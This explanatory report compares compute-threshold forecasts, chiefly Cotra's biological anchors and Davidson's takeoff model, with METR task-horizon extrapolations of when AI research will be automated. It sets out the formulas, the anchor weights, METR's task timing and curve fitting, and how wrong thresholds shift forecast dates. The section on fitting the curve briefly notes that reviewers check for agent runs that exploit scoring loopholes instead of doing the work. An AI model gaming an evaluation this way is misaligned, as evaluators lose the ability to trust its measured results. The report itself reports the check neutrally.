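# Comparing task-horizon and compute-threshold forecasts of when AI research will be automated

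## How a forecast turns a growing quantity into a date

Researchers at AI companies improve AI systems by writing software, training models, running experiments and deciding which ideas to try next, and AI systems already do some of this work. A forecast of when AI research will be automated estimates when AI systems will do all of it, or so close to all that human researchers hardly affect the pace. Forecasters are especially interested in this event because AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement, and later milestones might then follow quickly.

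Two kinds of forecast try to date the automation of AI research. A compute-threshold forecast estimates how much computation developers will need to train a system that reaches this milestone, and when they will have that much. Some well-known versions used the human brain as a guide to the amount. A horizon-based forecast tracks the length of tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It then extends the trend to the length that the forecaster judges to mark the milestone.

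### The two quantities

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that forecasters talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A training run of 10^27 FLOP is one OOM above a run of 10^26 FLOP.

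A raw count of training FLOP leaves out improvements in algorithms. If researchers find an algorithm that reaches the same performance with a fifth of the arithmetic, each FLOP achieves as much as five did before. Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference year. Suppose last year's best model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and this year its developer uses 2.6 times as much computation with algorithms five times as efficient. The new model took 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but its effective compute is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the amount last year's algorithms would have needed to match it.

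Those growth rates are real estimates for early 2026 that Thomas Kwa used in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Together they give growth of about 13x a year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, puts the growth of effective compute at roughly 10x a year. Davidson and Houlden assumed that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software, while Kwa's figures imply that software contributed a little over 60%.

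The efficiency part is less certain, because estimating it means comparing how much compute two equally capable models took to train, and that requires a measure of capability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, acknowledge this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also doubt that a single figure for training compute is still enough to determine how capable a model is. Their website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that merges many benchmark results into one score. In their model, each OOM of effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points, so the two measures are interchangeable by construction.

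Task-horizon forecasts track an agent's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years.

### What counts as automating AI research

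Forecasters predict dates for several different events. The least demanding in common use is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as having arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition compares a company with only AI coders to one with only human coders, so AI can meet it while people still write some kinds of code better.

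AI research requires both coding and what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Kwa's milestone, more than 99% automation of AI research and development, covers both. In Kwa's model, the automated share f approaches 100% but never reaches it. Automated tasks take almost no time, so nearly all the time goes to the work people still do, and the speedup equals 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work doubles output per researcher, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa put the share at 25–50% in January 2026, which implies a speedup of 1.33x to 2x.

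A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all AI research and development, so the company no longer needs human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a test much like the one for AC. A company with a SAR would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Davidson and Houlden define full automation more strictly in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think at 30 times human speed.

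A more demanding milestone than SAR is AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, which the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI). The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) requires that such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Full economic automation is the most demanding milestone because it also includes physical work.

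The ranking is most certain at the top. The order of AC and 99% automation is less certain, because AC tests only coding while 99% automation measures a share of all research tasks. An AI could do 99% of the tasks and still fail the AC test if the missing 1% included coding that nothing else can replace. Kwa treats the 99% date as a prediction of roughly when AC or SAR arrives, and the milestone can't be placed much more precisely than that.

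So two forecasters who name different years may not disagree, because they may be dating different milestones. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's own medians were 2030 for AC and 2031 for SAR, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Much larger gaps can come from wording. The same post cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations, although the two events sound almost identical.

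The gap between milestones is itself a forecast, so subtracting a standard gap does not fix the problem. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project took Kokotajlo's settings and changed only the rate at which AI improves at research taste, the time from AC to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years. Forecasts also assume different conditions. Since August 2026, the group's dates have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecaster who allows for regulation or a deliberate slowdown should name a later year even if they agree on everything else.

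### The arithmetic that both families share

Call the present level of the growing quantity Q₀, the factor by which it grows each year g, and the level at which the milestone arrives Q*. After t years of steady growth the quantity stands at Q₀ × g^t. Set that equal to Q*, take logarithms, and the waiting time comes out:

`t = log(Q* / Q₀) / log(g)`

The forecast divides the distance left to the milestone by the distance covered each year. In an example with invented numbers, the best model today has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, and the milestone needs 10^30, which is three orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. If effective compute grows tenfold, or one OOM, a year, the milestone arrives in three years.

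Horizon-based forecasters usually quote a doubling time instead of g. The time needed to grow from Q₀ to Q* is then the number of doublings between them multiplied by the doubling time.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a real forecast that uses only these three ingredients. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. The growing quantity is uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x, that the growing quantity doubled every five months, and that AC would arrive when uplift reached 20x. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in about May 2028.

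Of the three ingredients, Q* has the weakest evidence. Nobody can measure it directly, because the milestone has not happened yet. Researchers can at least try to measure Q₀ and g, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### What a wrong threshold costs

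Suppose the true threshold is k times the one in the forecast. Putting k × Q* into the formula adds one term to the waiting time:

`shift in the date = log(k) / log(g)`

The error in the date depends on the growth rate and the factor by which the threshold is wrong, but not on Q₀ or Q*. In the invented example, where the quantity grows 10x a year, a threshold ten times too low makes the forecast one year too early, even if the milestone is thirty years away. Faster growth makes the error smaller. The same mistake makes the forecast six months too early at 100x a year and more than three years too early at 2x a year.

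This is one reason it matters whether a forecaster counts algorithmic progress. At Kwa's rates, an error of one order of magnitude shifts the forecast date by 2.4 years in physical compute but only 11 months in effective compute. But a forecast in effective compute also depends on the estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which is the less reliable of the two components.

The same rule applies to task length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* notes that a tenfold measurement error would shift the arrival of a capability by only about two years, since tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings at seven months each. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026, the shift would be 13 months. In that update, Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for AC (at 80% reliability) from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. That threefold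 cut equals 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved by well over a year, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower threshold probably explains less than half of the change.

Even when a quantity grows fast, a large disagreement about the threshold can move the forecast date by years. Kokotajlo had earlier wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough for AC, or whether AC would require a horizon of 100 years. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings. That moves the date by six years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by nearly three and a half years if it doubles every four.

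Errors in the present level follow the same rule, because only the ratio of Q* to Q₀ enters the formula. METR (2026) put the usual error bars on a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, which shifts the date by one doubling time either way. The shift can be larger when the starting level is small. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on present coding uplift. With that starting point, the quantity to extrapolate is 0.04 instead of 1, and AC moves from 2028 to 2030.

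An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more when more doublings remain. Ten doublings take 70 months at seven months each and 40 months at four months each, and the gap would be twice as large for twenty. The growth rate seems to be measured more reliably than the horizons themselves, which helps horizon-based forecasts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that shift moves the date by about five months, however many doublings remain. The reanalysis could not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time. It also does not settle which years to fit. When METR's researchers used only the 2024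 and 2025 data, their date for month-long tasks came about two and a half years sooner.

Under this rule, the choice of milestone can also move the forecast date by years. Kwa's automated share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, and Kwa gives a range for its steepness. Within that range, going from 99% to 99.9% automation requires between 30 and 16,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grows 13x a year, that step takes between 1.4 and 3.8 years.

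All of this assumes steady growth, which few forecasters expect. Kwa has physical computation growing 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing over the following decades to 1.25x, at which point one OOM takes ten years. AI that speeds up research has the opposite effect. How far a mistaken threshold moves the date depends on the growth rate during the extra stretch it adds, so the same mistake moves the date less in the middle of a boom than after one.

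Choosing between the two families raises three questions. Do they give the same date for the same milestone? How far does each forecast move when agents improve faster than expected? Faster improvement directly changes Q₀ and g in a horizon-based forecast, while a compute requirement can stay the same until the forecaster revises it. And does a measured trend depend less on prior assumptions than an estimated compute requirement does, given that in both cases somebody has to choose Q* before the milestone occurs?

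## Forecasts that set a computing requirement for human-level AI

Compute-threshold forecasters have to estimate Q*, in FLOP, for a system that nobody has trained. The best-known attempt, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), bases its estimates on biology because the human brain already does what such a system should do. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation takes place in a brain, in a human childhood and in the whole of animal evolution. She used each figure to guess how much computation training an AI would take, then asked when a company could afford that much. The report was a draft, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she described its particular estimates as "very much in flux".

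TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra used it to mean AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She described two routes to it. One is AI that can do a wide range of jobs, and the other is an automated scientist or engineer that does the hardest parts of research with little human help. The second route is very close to the automation of AI research, but TAI itself is a different event. Her date is therefore for one of the more demanding milestones, and someone who accepted all her inputs could still expect AI research to be automated earlier.

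### The cost of training a brain-sized network

Three of Cotra's six anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, share one method. It starts from the human brain's computing speed, very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience at human speed (a "subjective second"), to allow for the state of AI designs in 2020.

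Next comes size. The numbers that training adjusts are a network's parameters, and networks of a given type do a fairly constant amount of arithmetic with each one. From that ratio Cotra put the model at about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Bigger networks need more examples to learn from, and researchers can measure how many more on the networks they already have. In the rule Cotra used, the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The training requirement is then a product:

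`training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α`

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of examples, and H is the number of subjective seconds each example lasts.

Cotra worked through a smaller case, in which a developer wants a model that learns new video games as fast as a person does, and a tenth of a mouse's brainpower is enough. F is then 10^11 and P is 3 × 10^9. Learning a game takes about an hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training takes about 65 billion hour-long examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. She thought nobody had built such a model because it would be worth too little to justify that cost.

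### Horizon length and time horizon

Cotra called H the effective horizon length and named it as her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the amount of experience a model must go through before training gets a useful signal about whether the model is improving. A model learning to predict the next word gets a signal at every word, but one learning to run a company from whether the company survives might wait years for each signal, using computation the whole time.

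Cotra's argument for long horizons began with how slowly AI models learn. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals reach their level in a few years. She expected a transformative model to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to find it. Evolution produced the human method through selection over whole generations, and she took a generation as a naive default for how long each training signal might take.

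She also had reasons to expect something much shorter. People can reward good intermediate steps without waiting for the final result. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or learn a skill on small problems that carries over to large ones. The slow skills might also be simple enough to need few examples.

The compute requirement depends heavily on the mix of short and long skills in the training examples. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that play out over 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Moving from 80% to 20% raises the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude, and nobody knew the share's actual value.

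Horizon length describes how a model is trained, while METR's time horizon describes what a finished system can do. Both are lengths of time, but one can be much longer than the other. For example, OpenAI's system for the game DOTA learned with a horizon length of about two minutes and won games that typically last about twenty.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, conflates the length of task an agent can finish with Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience a model needs for each training signal. It treats her shortest horizon, a few seconds, as ruled out because METR has found that agents already finish much longer tasks. But an agent can finish an hour-long task after learning mostly from feedback on much shorter stretches of work. If today's agents learned this way, their success supports the short-horizon anchor, which requires less compute than the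 longer-horizon ones.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the possible horizons into three bands, each covering a thousandfold range, which gave her three neural-network anchors. She based the other three anchors on the genome, a human lifetime and evolution. All the requirements below are in FLOP and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
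| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | One signal per 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | One signal per 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | One signal per 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
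| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar's training used. Cotra thought human-level AI would take more, because AI models need far more data than a child and human-made products tend to cost much more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She added three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, and gave the result a wide spread.

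For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's speed and the long horizons but cut the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. She was sceptical because such a network would do millions of operations with each parameter, while existing ones do between one and a hundred. A mouse's genome is also about as large as a human's, so by this reasoning the model that learns video games would have cost only a few million dollars, and somebody should already have built it.

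The evolution anchor multiplies three rough figures. Cotra supposed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that the typical one was about as complex as a nematode worm, with 10^4 FLOP per second, and that these conditions lasted for 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^41 FLOP. She thought AI developers could probably need less, since natural selection wasn't optimized to save computation, but she did not lower the figure, partly because she might have undercounted elsewhere.

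Before combining the anchors, Cotra adjusted them for the fact that no one had yet trained a transformative model. If 10^23 FLOP were enough, AlphaStar's developer could have trained one in 2019. She set the probability of requirements below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others.

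Cotra set the weights last, starting from the long-horizon network as a cautious default and putting 80% on that or something needing less compute being enough. She favoured the medium horizon because it seemed plausible that the tricks for shortening horizons would save two or three OOMs, but less plausible that they would save five or six. The weighted distributions add up to a mixture that spans more than 20 OOMs, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out. But according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and the model gives nearly the same date with the medium-horizon anchor alone.

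### From a requirement to 2050

To get a date, Cotra forecast how much a company would spend on its largest training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the requirement. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out all three forecasts and Cotra's reasons for them.

Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025 and a $100 billion run by 2040, with spending doubling a little more slowly than every two years. She based the second figure on how much a large technology company could raise for a project it believed in. Once spending reached about 1% of the largest national economy, a ceiling she took from the Manhattan and Apollo projects, it would grow only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years.

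Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a finding that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because nobody can optimise directly for a task that no system can yet do, so she used halving times of two to three and a half years. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

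These inputs allow a rough calculation for 2050. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and would buy 4 × 10^20 after the price halves twelve times. Spending would have reached its ceiling, about $500 billion for the United States, which would buy 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Thirty years of better algorithms would multiply this by 1,000 if the computing requirement halves every three years, and by 33,000 if it halves every two. The largest training run of 2050 would then be equivalent to between 2 × 10^35 and 7 × 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above the medium-horizon median and below the long-horizon median.

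Cotra's model makes this comparison for every anchor and every year:

`P(affordable by year t) = sum over anchors of weight × P(requirement ≤ compute affordable in year t)`

The model assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if it requires more computation than evolution did. With her best guesses, the probability of it arriving was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

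Cotra gave her median as 2050. Later accounts sometimes give a slightly later year, with *Biological Anchors* putting the 50% point at 2052 and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* using 2053. The figures probably differ only because Cotra rounded, since her model reached 46% in 2050 and must cross 50% a little later. She considered a far wider range reasonable. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians of 2040 for her aggressive settings and 2090 for her conservative ones.

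The model also gave 2090 when some of its inputs came from other forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) questions that matched some of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put their median answers into the model and left the compute requirement unchanged. The resulting date was 40 years later, mostly because the superforecasters' answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, whereas Cotra's figure in this comparison was 2.5 years. The superforecasters were too cautious on at least one point. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had passed that by 2023.

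In 2022 Cotra also brought her own median forward to 2040, although she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model's results had been close to her overall view when she posted the report.

### Davidson's framework: AI that helps before it can do everything

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up its own development before reaching the threshold. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* introduces a 2023 report in which Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, replaced the single threshold with a gradual climb. His central estimate of the compute required for AI that can do every cognitive task was 10^36 effective FLOP, with 2020 as the reference year. That lies between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon medians.

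AI that can do 20% of the tasks would need about 10^32 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times less than AI that can do all of them. This ratio is called the effective FLOP gap. AI that can do 1% of the tasks would need about 100 times less than AI that can do 20%.

When the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a percentage of tasks that AI can do, it weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a clerk's. AI must also be able to do the task "readily", meaning that organisations would find the switch profitable and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. Fully automating the task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

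The loop begins when developers train a larger model that automates some of the tasks in chip design and AI research. People move to the remaining tasks, so the same number of researchers gets more done. Chips become cheaper and algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and makes the next model capable of more tasks. Investors also put in more money when they see that AI is valuable.

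The tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the process. If AI writes everyone's emails and the workers all turn to coding, replacing people at coding takes more AI than before. Physical equipment can limit the process even more. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed fixed.

The resulting forecast, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. To increase by four orders of magnitude in that time, effective compute has to grow about 21x a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at about 3.6x a year, and at that rate the same increase would take a little over seven years. Faster research and extra investment account for the difference.

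The width of the gap therefore matters a great deal, but Davidson could not measure it, so he relied on indirect comparisons that point in different directions. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people do nearly all the tasks in the economy and chimpanzees do almost none. By Cotra's formula, a network three times larger takes about seven times as much computation to train, which would make the gap less than one order of magnitude. The difficulty of reorganising work around a partly capable AI also suggests a narrow gap, because firms may not hand over even 20% of tasks until AI can almost do the rest.

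Other evidence suggests a wide gap. AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, so the first tasks may be automated long before the last. Tasks may also differ in horizon length. If the easiest fifth needed only short-horizon training and the hardest needed long-horizon training, Cotra's medians would imply a gap of seven OOMs. Davidson's estimate of four OOMs is a compromise, and the same evidence would fit two or six about as well.

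A narrow gap between the compute required to automate 20% of tasks and the compute required to automate all of them shortens the time between those two points, but it can delay full automation. If full automation requires 10^36, a gap of one order of magnitude means that AI can perform 20% of tasks only at 10^35. Until then AI contributes little to research, so effective compute has to grow to almost 10^35 without its help.

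With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the model reached full automation of cognitive tasks around 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a median of 2043, perhaps because a single run on best guesses need not match the median of many runs with varied inputs. Both dates were about a decade earlier than Cotra's, even though 10^36 is a high requirement compared with her anchors.

Lowering the computing requirement by five orders of magnitude brought the date forward by only six to nine years. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cited an aggressive version of Davidson's model with a median requirement of 10^31, which gave full automation in late 2033. Other inputs in that version may also have been more aggressive.

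### GATE: investment as a result of the model

Davidson had to assume how quickly spending on AI would rise, whereas GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates it. In GATE, an imagined planner divides the economy's output each year between consumption and several kinds of investment, including computer chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner looks ahead, so if AI will soon be able to do valuable work, it builds computing capacity before that work begins.

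In GATE, automation raises output, which leaves more to invest in the computation that automates further tasks. The planner can't build everything at once because costs rise with the speed of expansion. GATE also tracks wages and economic growth, so it can be used to study how automation affects workers as well as when it happens.

GATE links computation to capability in much the same way as Davidson's model. Effective compute grows through better hardware, better algorithms and more spending. As it grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, until it reaches a level, chosen by the user, at which all tasks are automated. GATE also assumes that investors are better informed than real ones are. This tends to make its forecast dates too early, because a planner who knows in advance what AI will be worth invests sooner and more heavily than a company that has to persuade its lenders.

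### What the forecasters measured and what they judged

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes compute as a concrete proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. It is concrete on the machine side of the comparison, where Cotra had records of chip prices and of the computation used in past training runs, along with experiments on how much data larger networks need. The size of the genome is also well established, but the brain's speed is much less certain. Her report estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second. Those two estimates alone leave a range of more than two orders of magnitude.

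No measurement connects these estimates to the computation that a transformative model needs. Cotra chose the tenfold allowance for 2020 designs, the three bands of horizon length and the weights on the anchors by judgement, as she acknowledged. She gave an 80% chance that the computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but wrote that she could see how someone might put the chance closer to a third. Most of the probability would then fall on the evolution anchor or on even larger requirements. Critics have emphasised how much freedom these choices leave the forecaster.

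Judgement also affected the growth rates. The halving time measured for ImageNet was 16 months, but the forecast used two to three and a half years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies algorithmic progress as the forecast's largest error, because efficiency grew about threefold a year rather than the roughly 30% that Cotra and Davidson had expected. A 2025 re-run of Davidson's model with updated growth rates gave 2030.

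Davidson could use data on wages, research spending and past returns to research, but the 10^36 requirement and the effective FLOP gap were his own estimates. He acknowledged that no one could then straightforwardly measure the share of tasks AI can do. The economic part of GATE can use national statistics on output, capital and labour, but its users still have to supply a compute requirement and decide how automation increases as compute approaches it. A better model of investment can improve the estimate of when a given amount of compute will be available, but it provides no evidence about whether that amount is enough.

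## Forecasts that extrapolate the length of tasks AI can finish

Horizon-based forecasters, by contrast, start from agents they can test today. METR's measurements give them both the present time horizon and its doubling time.

The idea of measuring AI by how long tasks take humans predates METR's measurements. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit the researcher Richard Ngo with proposing it and note that Cotra's 2020 report discussed something similar. METR's contribution was to collect enough human completion times and agent runs to fit a curve.

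### Timing people on software tasks

METR's original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the remaining 66, which are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, so that the suite could also measure models from before 2023.

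One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules worked out from examples, takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips, ideally 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

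METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed more than 800 attempts at tasks. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

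Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, which come from HCAST and RE-Bench, succeeded, and METR averaged only the times of the successful ones. A task that most people failed is therefore assigned the time of the few who finished it, which makes it look shorter than it should. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the agents' horizons rose by 28–47%. This is at most a little over half a doubling, so it hardly changes a forecast date.

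The choice of people METR times matters more. On a small set of changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The length of tasks agents can finish may need to double another two to four times before they match a company's own researchers, who know their code well.

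The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining easy tasks doesn't make a longer one either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### Fitting the curve

METR runs each agent several times on every task (eight times in the original paper, six in its later evaluations) and marks each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly the score the human experts achieved. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the work.

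The next step is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

`P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))`

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. When the task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the agent has a 50% chance of success. The steepness β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the known values of t and the agent's results.

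Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, and the curve is symmetrical, so it crosses 50% after two doublings, which puts the agent's 50% horizon at one hour. Over those two doublings, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Each doubling of task length therefore halves the odds, so β = 1 with natural logarithms. The curve gives a 67% chance of success on half-hour tasks (odds of 2:1) and 11% on eight-hour tasks (odds of 1:8). The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

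Real agents are similar. In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes when OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore predicts difficulty on average, but tasks of the same length vary a lot.

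The equation also assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, but outside that range the relationship was close to METR's straight line. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

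### How fast the horizon has grown

METR first published its trend in March 2025 and later revised the paper to include OpenAI's o3. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, so the choice of reliability level barely affected the growth rate.

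Growth already seemed to be speeding up. o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain, and the time horizons of models released since 2024 had a doubling time of 143 days. METR applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. That is probably too short, because the people who labelled the problems underestimated how long the easiest ones take. This makes the weaker models' horizons look shorter than they were and the later growth look faster.

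In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had a loophole. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. Over the whole period since 2019 the doubling time stayed the same, though METR did not retest the earliest models and reused their old horizons. For more recent models it fell:

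| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two suites covered mostly the same models, so much of the difference comes from the tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of the early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days is within the original estimate's margin of error, but it suggests that the doubling time depends partly on the tasks used to measure it.

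The commentary *METR Time Horizons* described the new trend as a doubling every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A company could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of the company's computing power, but once it takes a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total.

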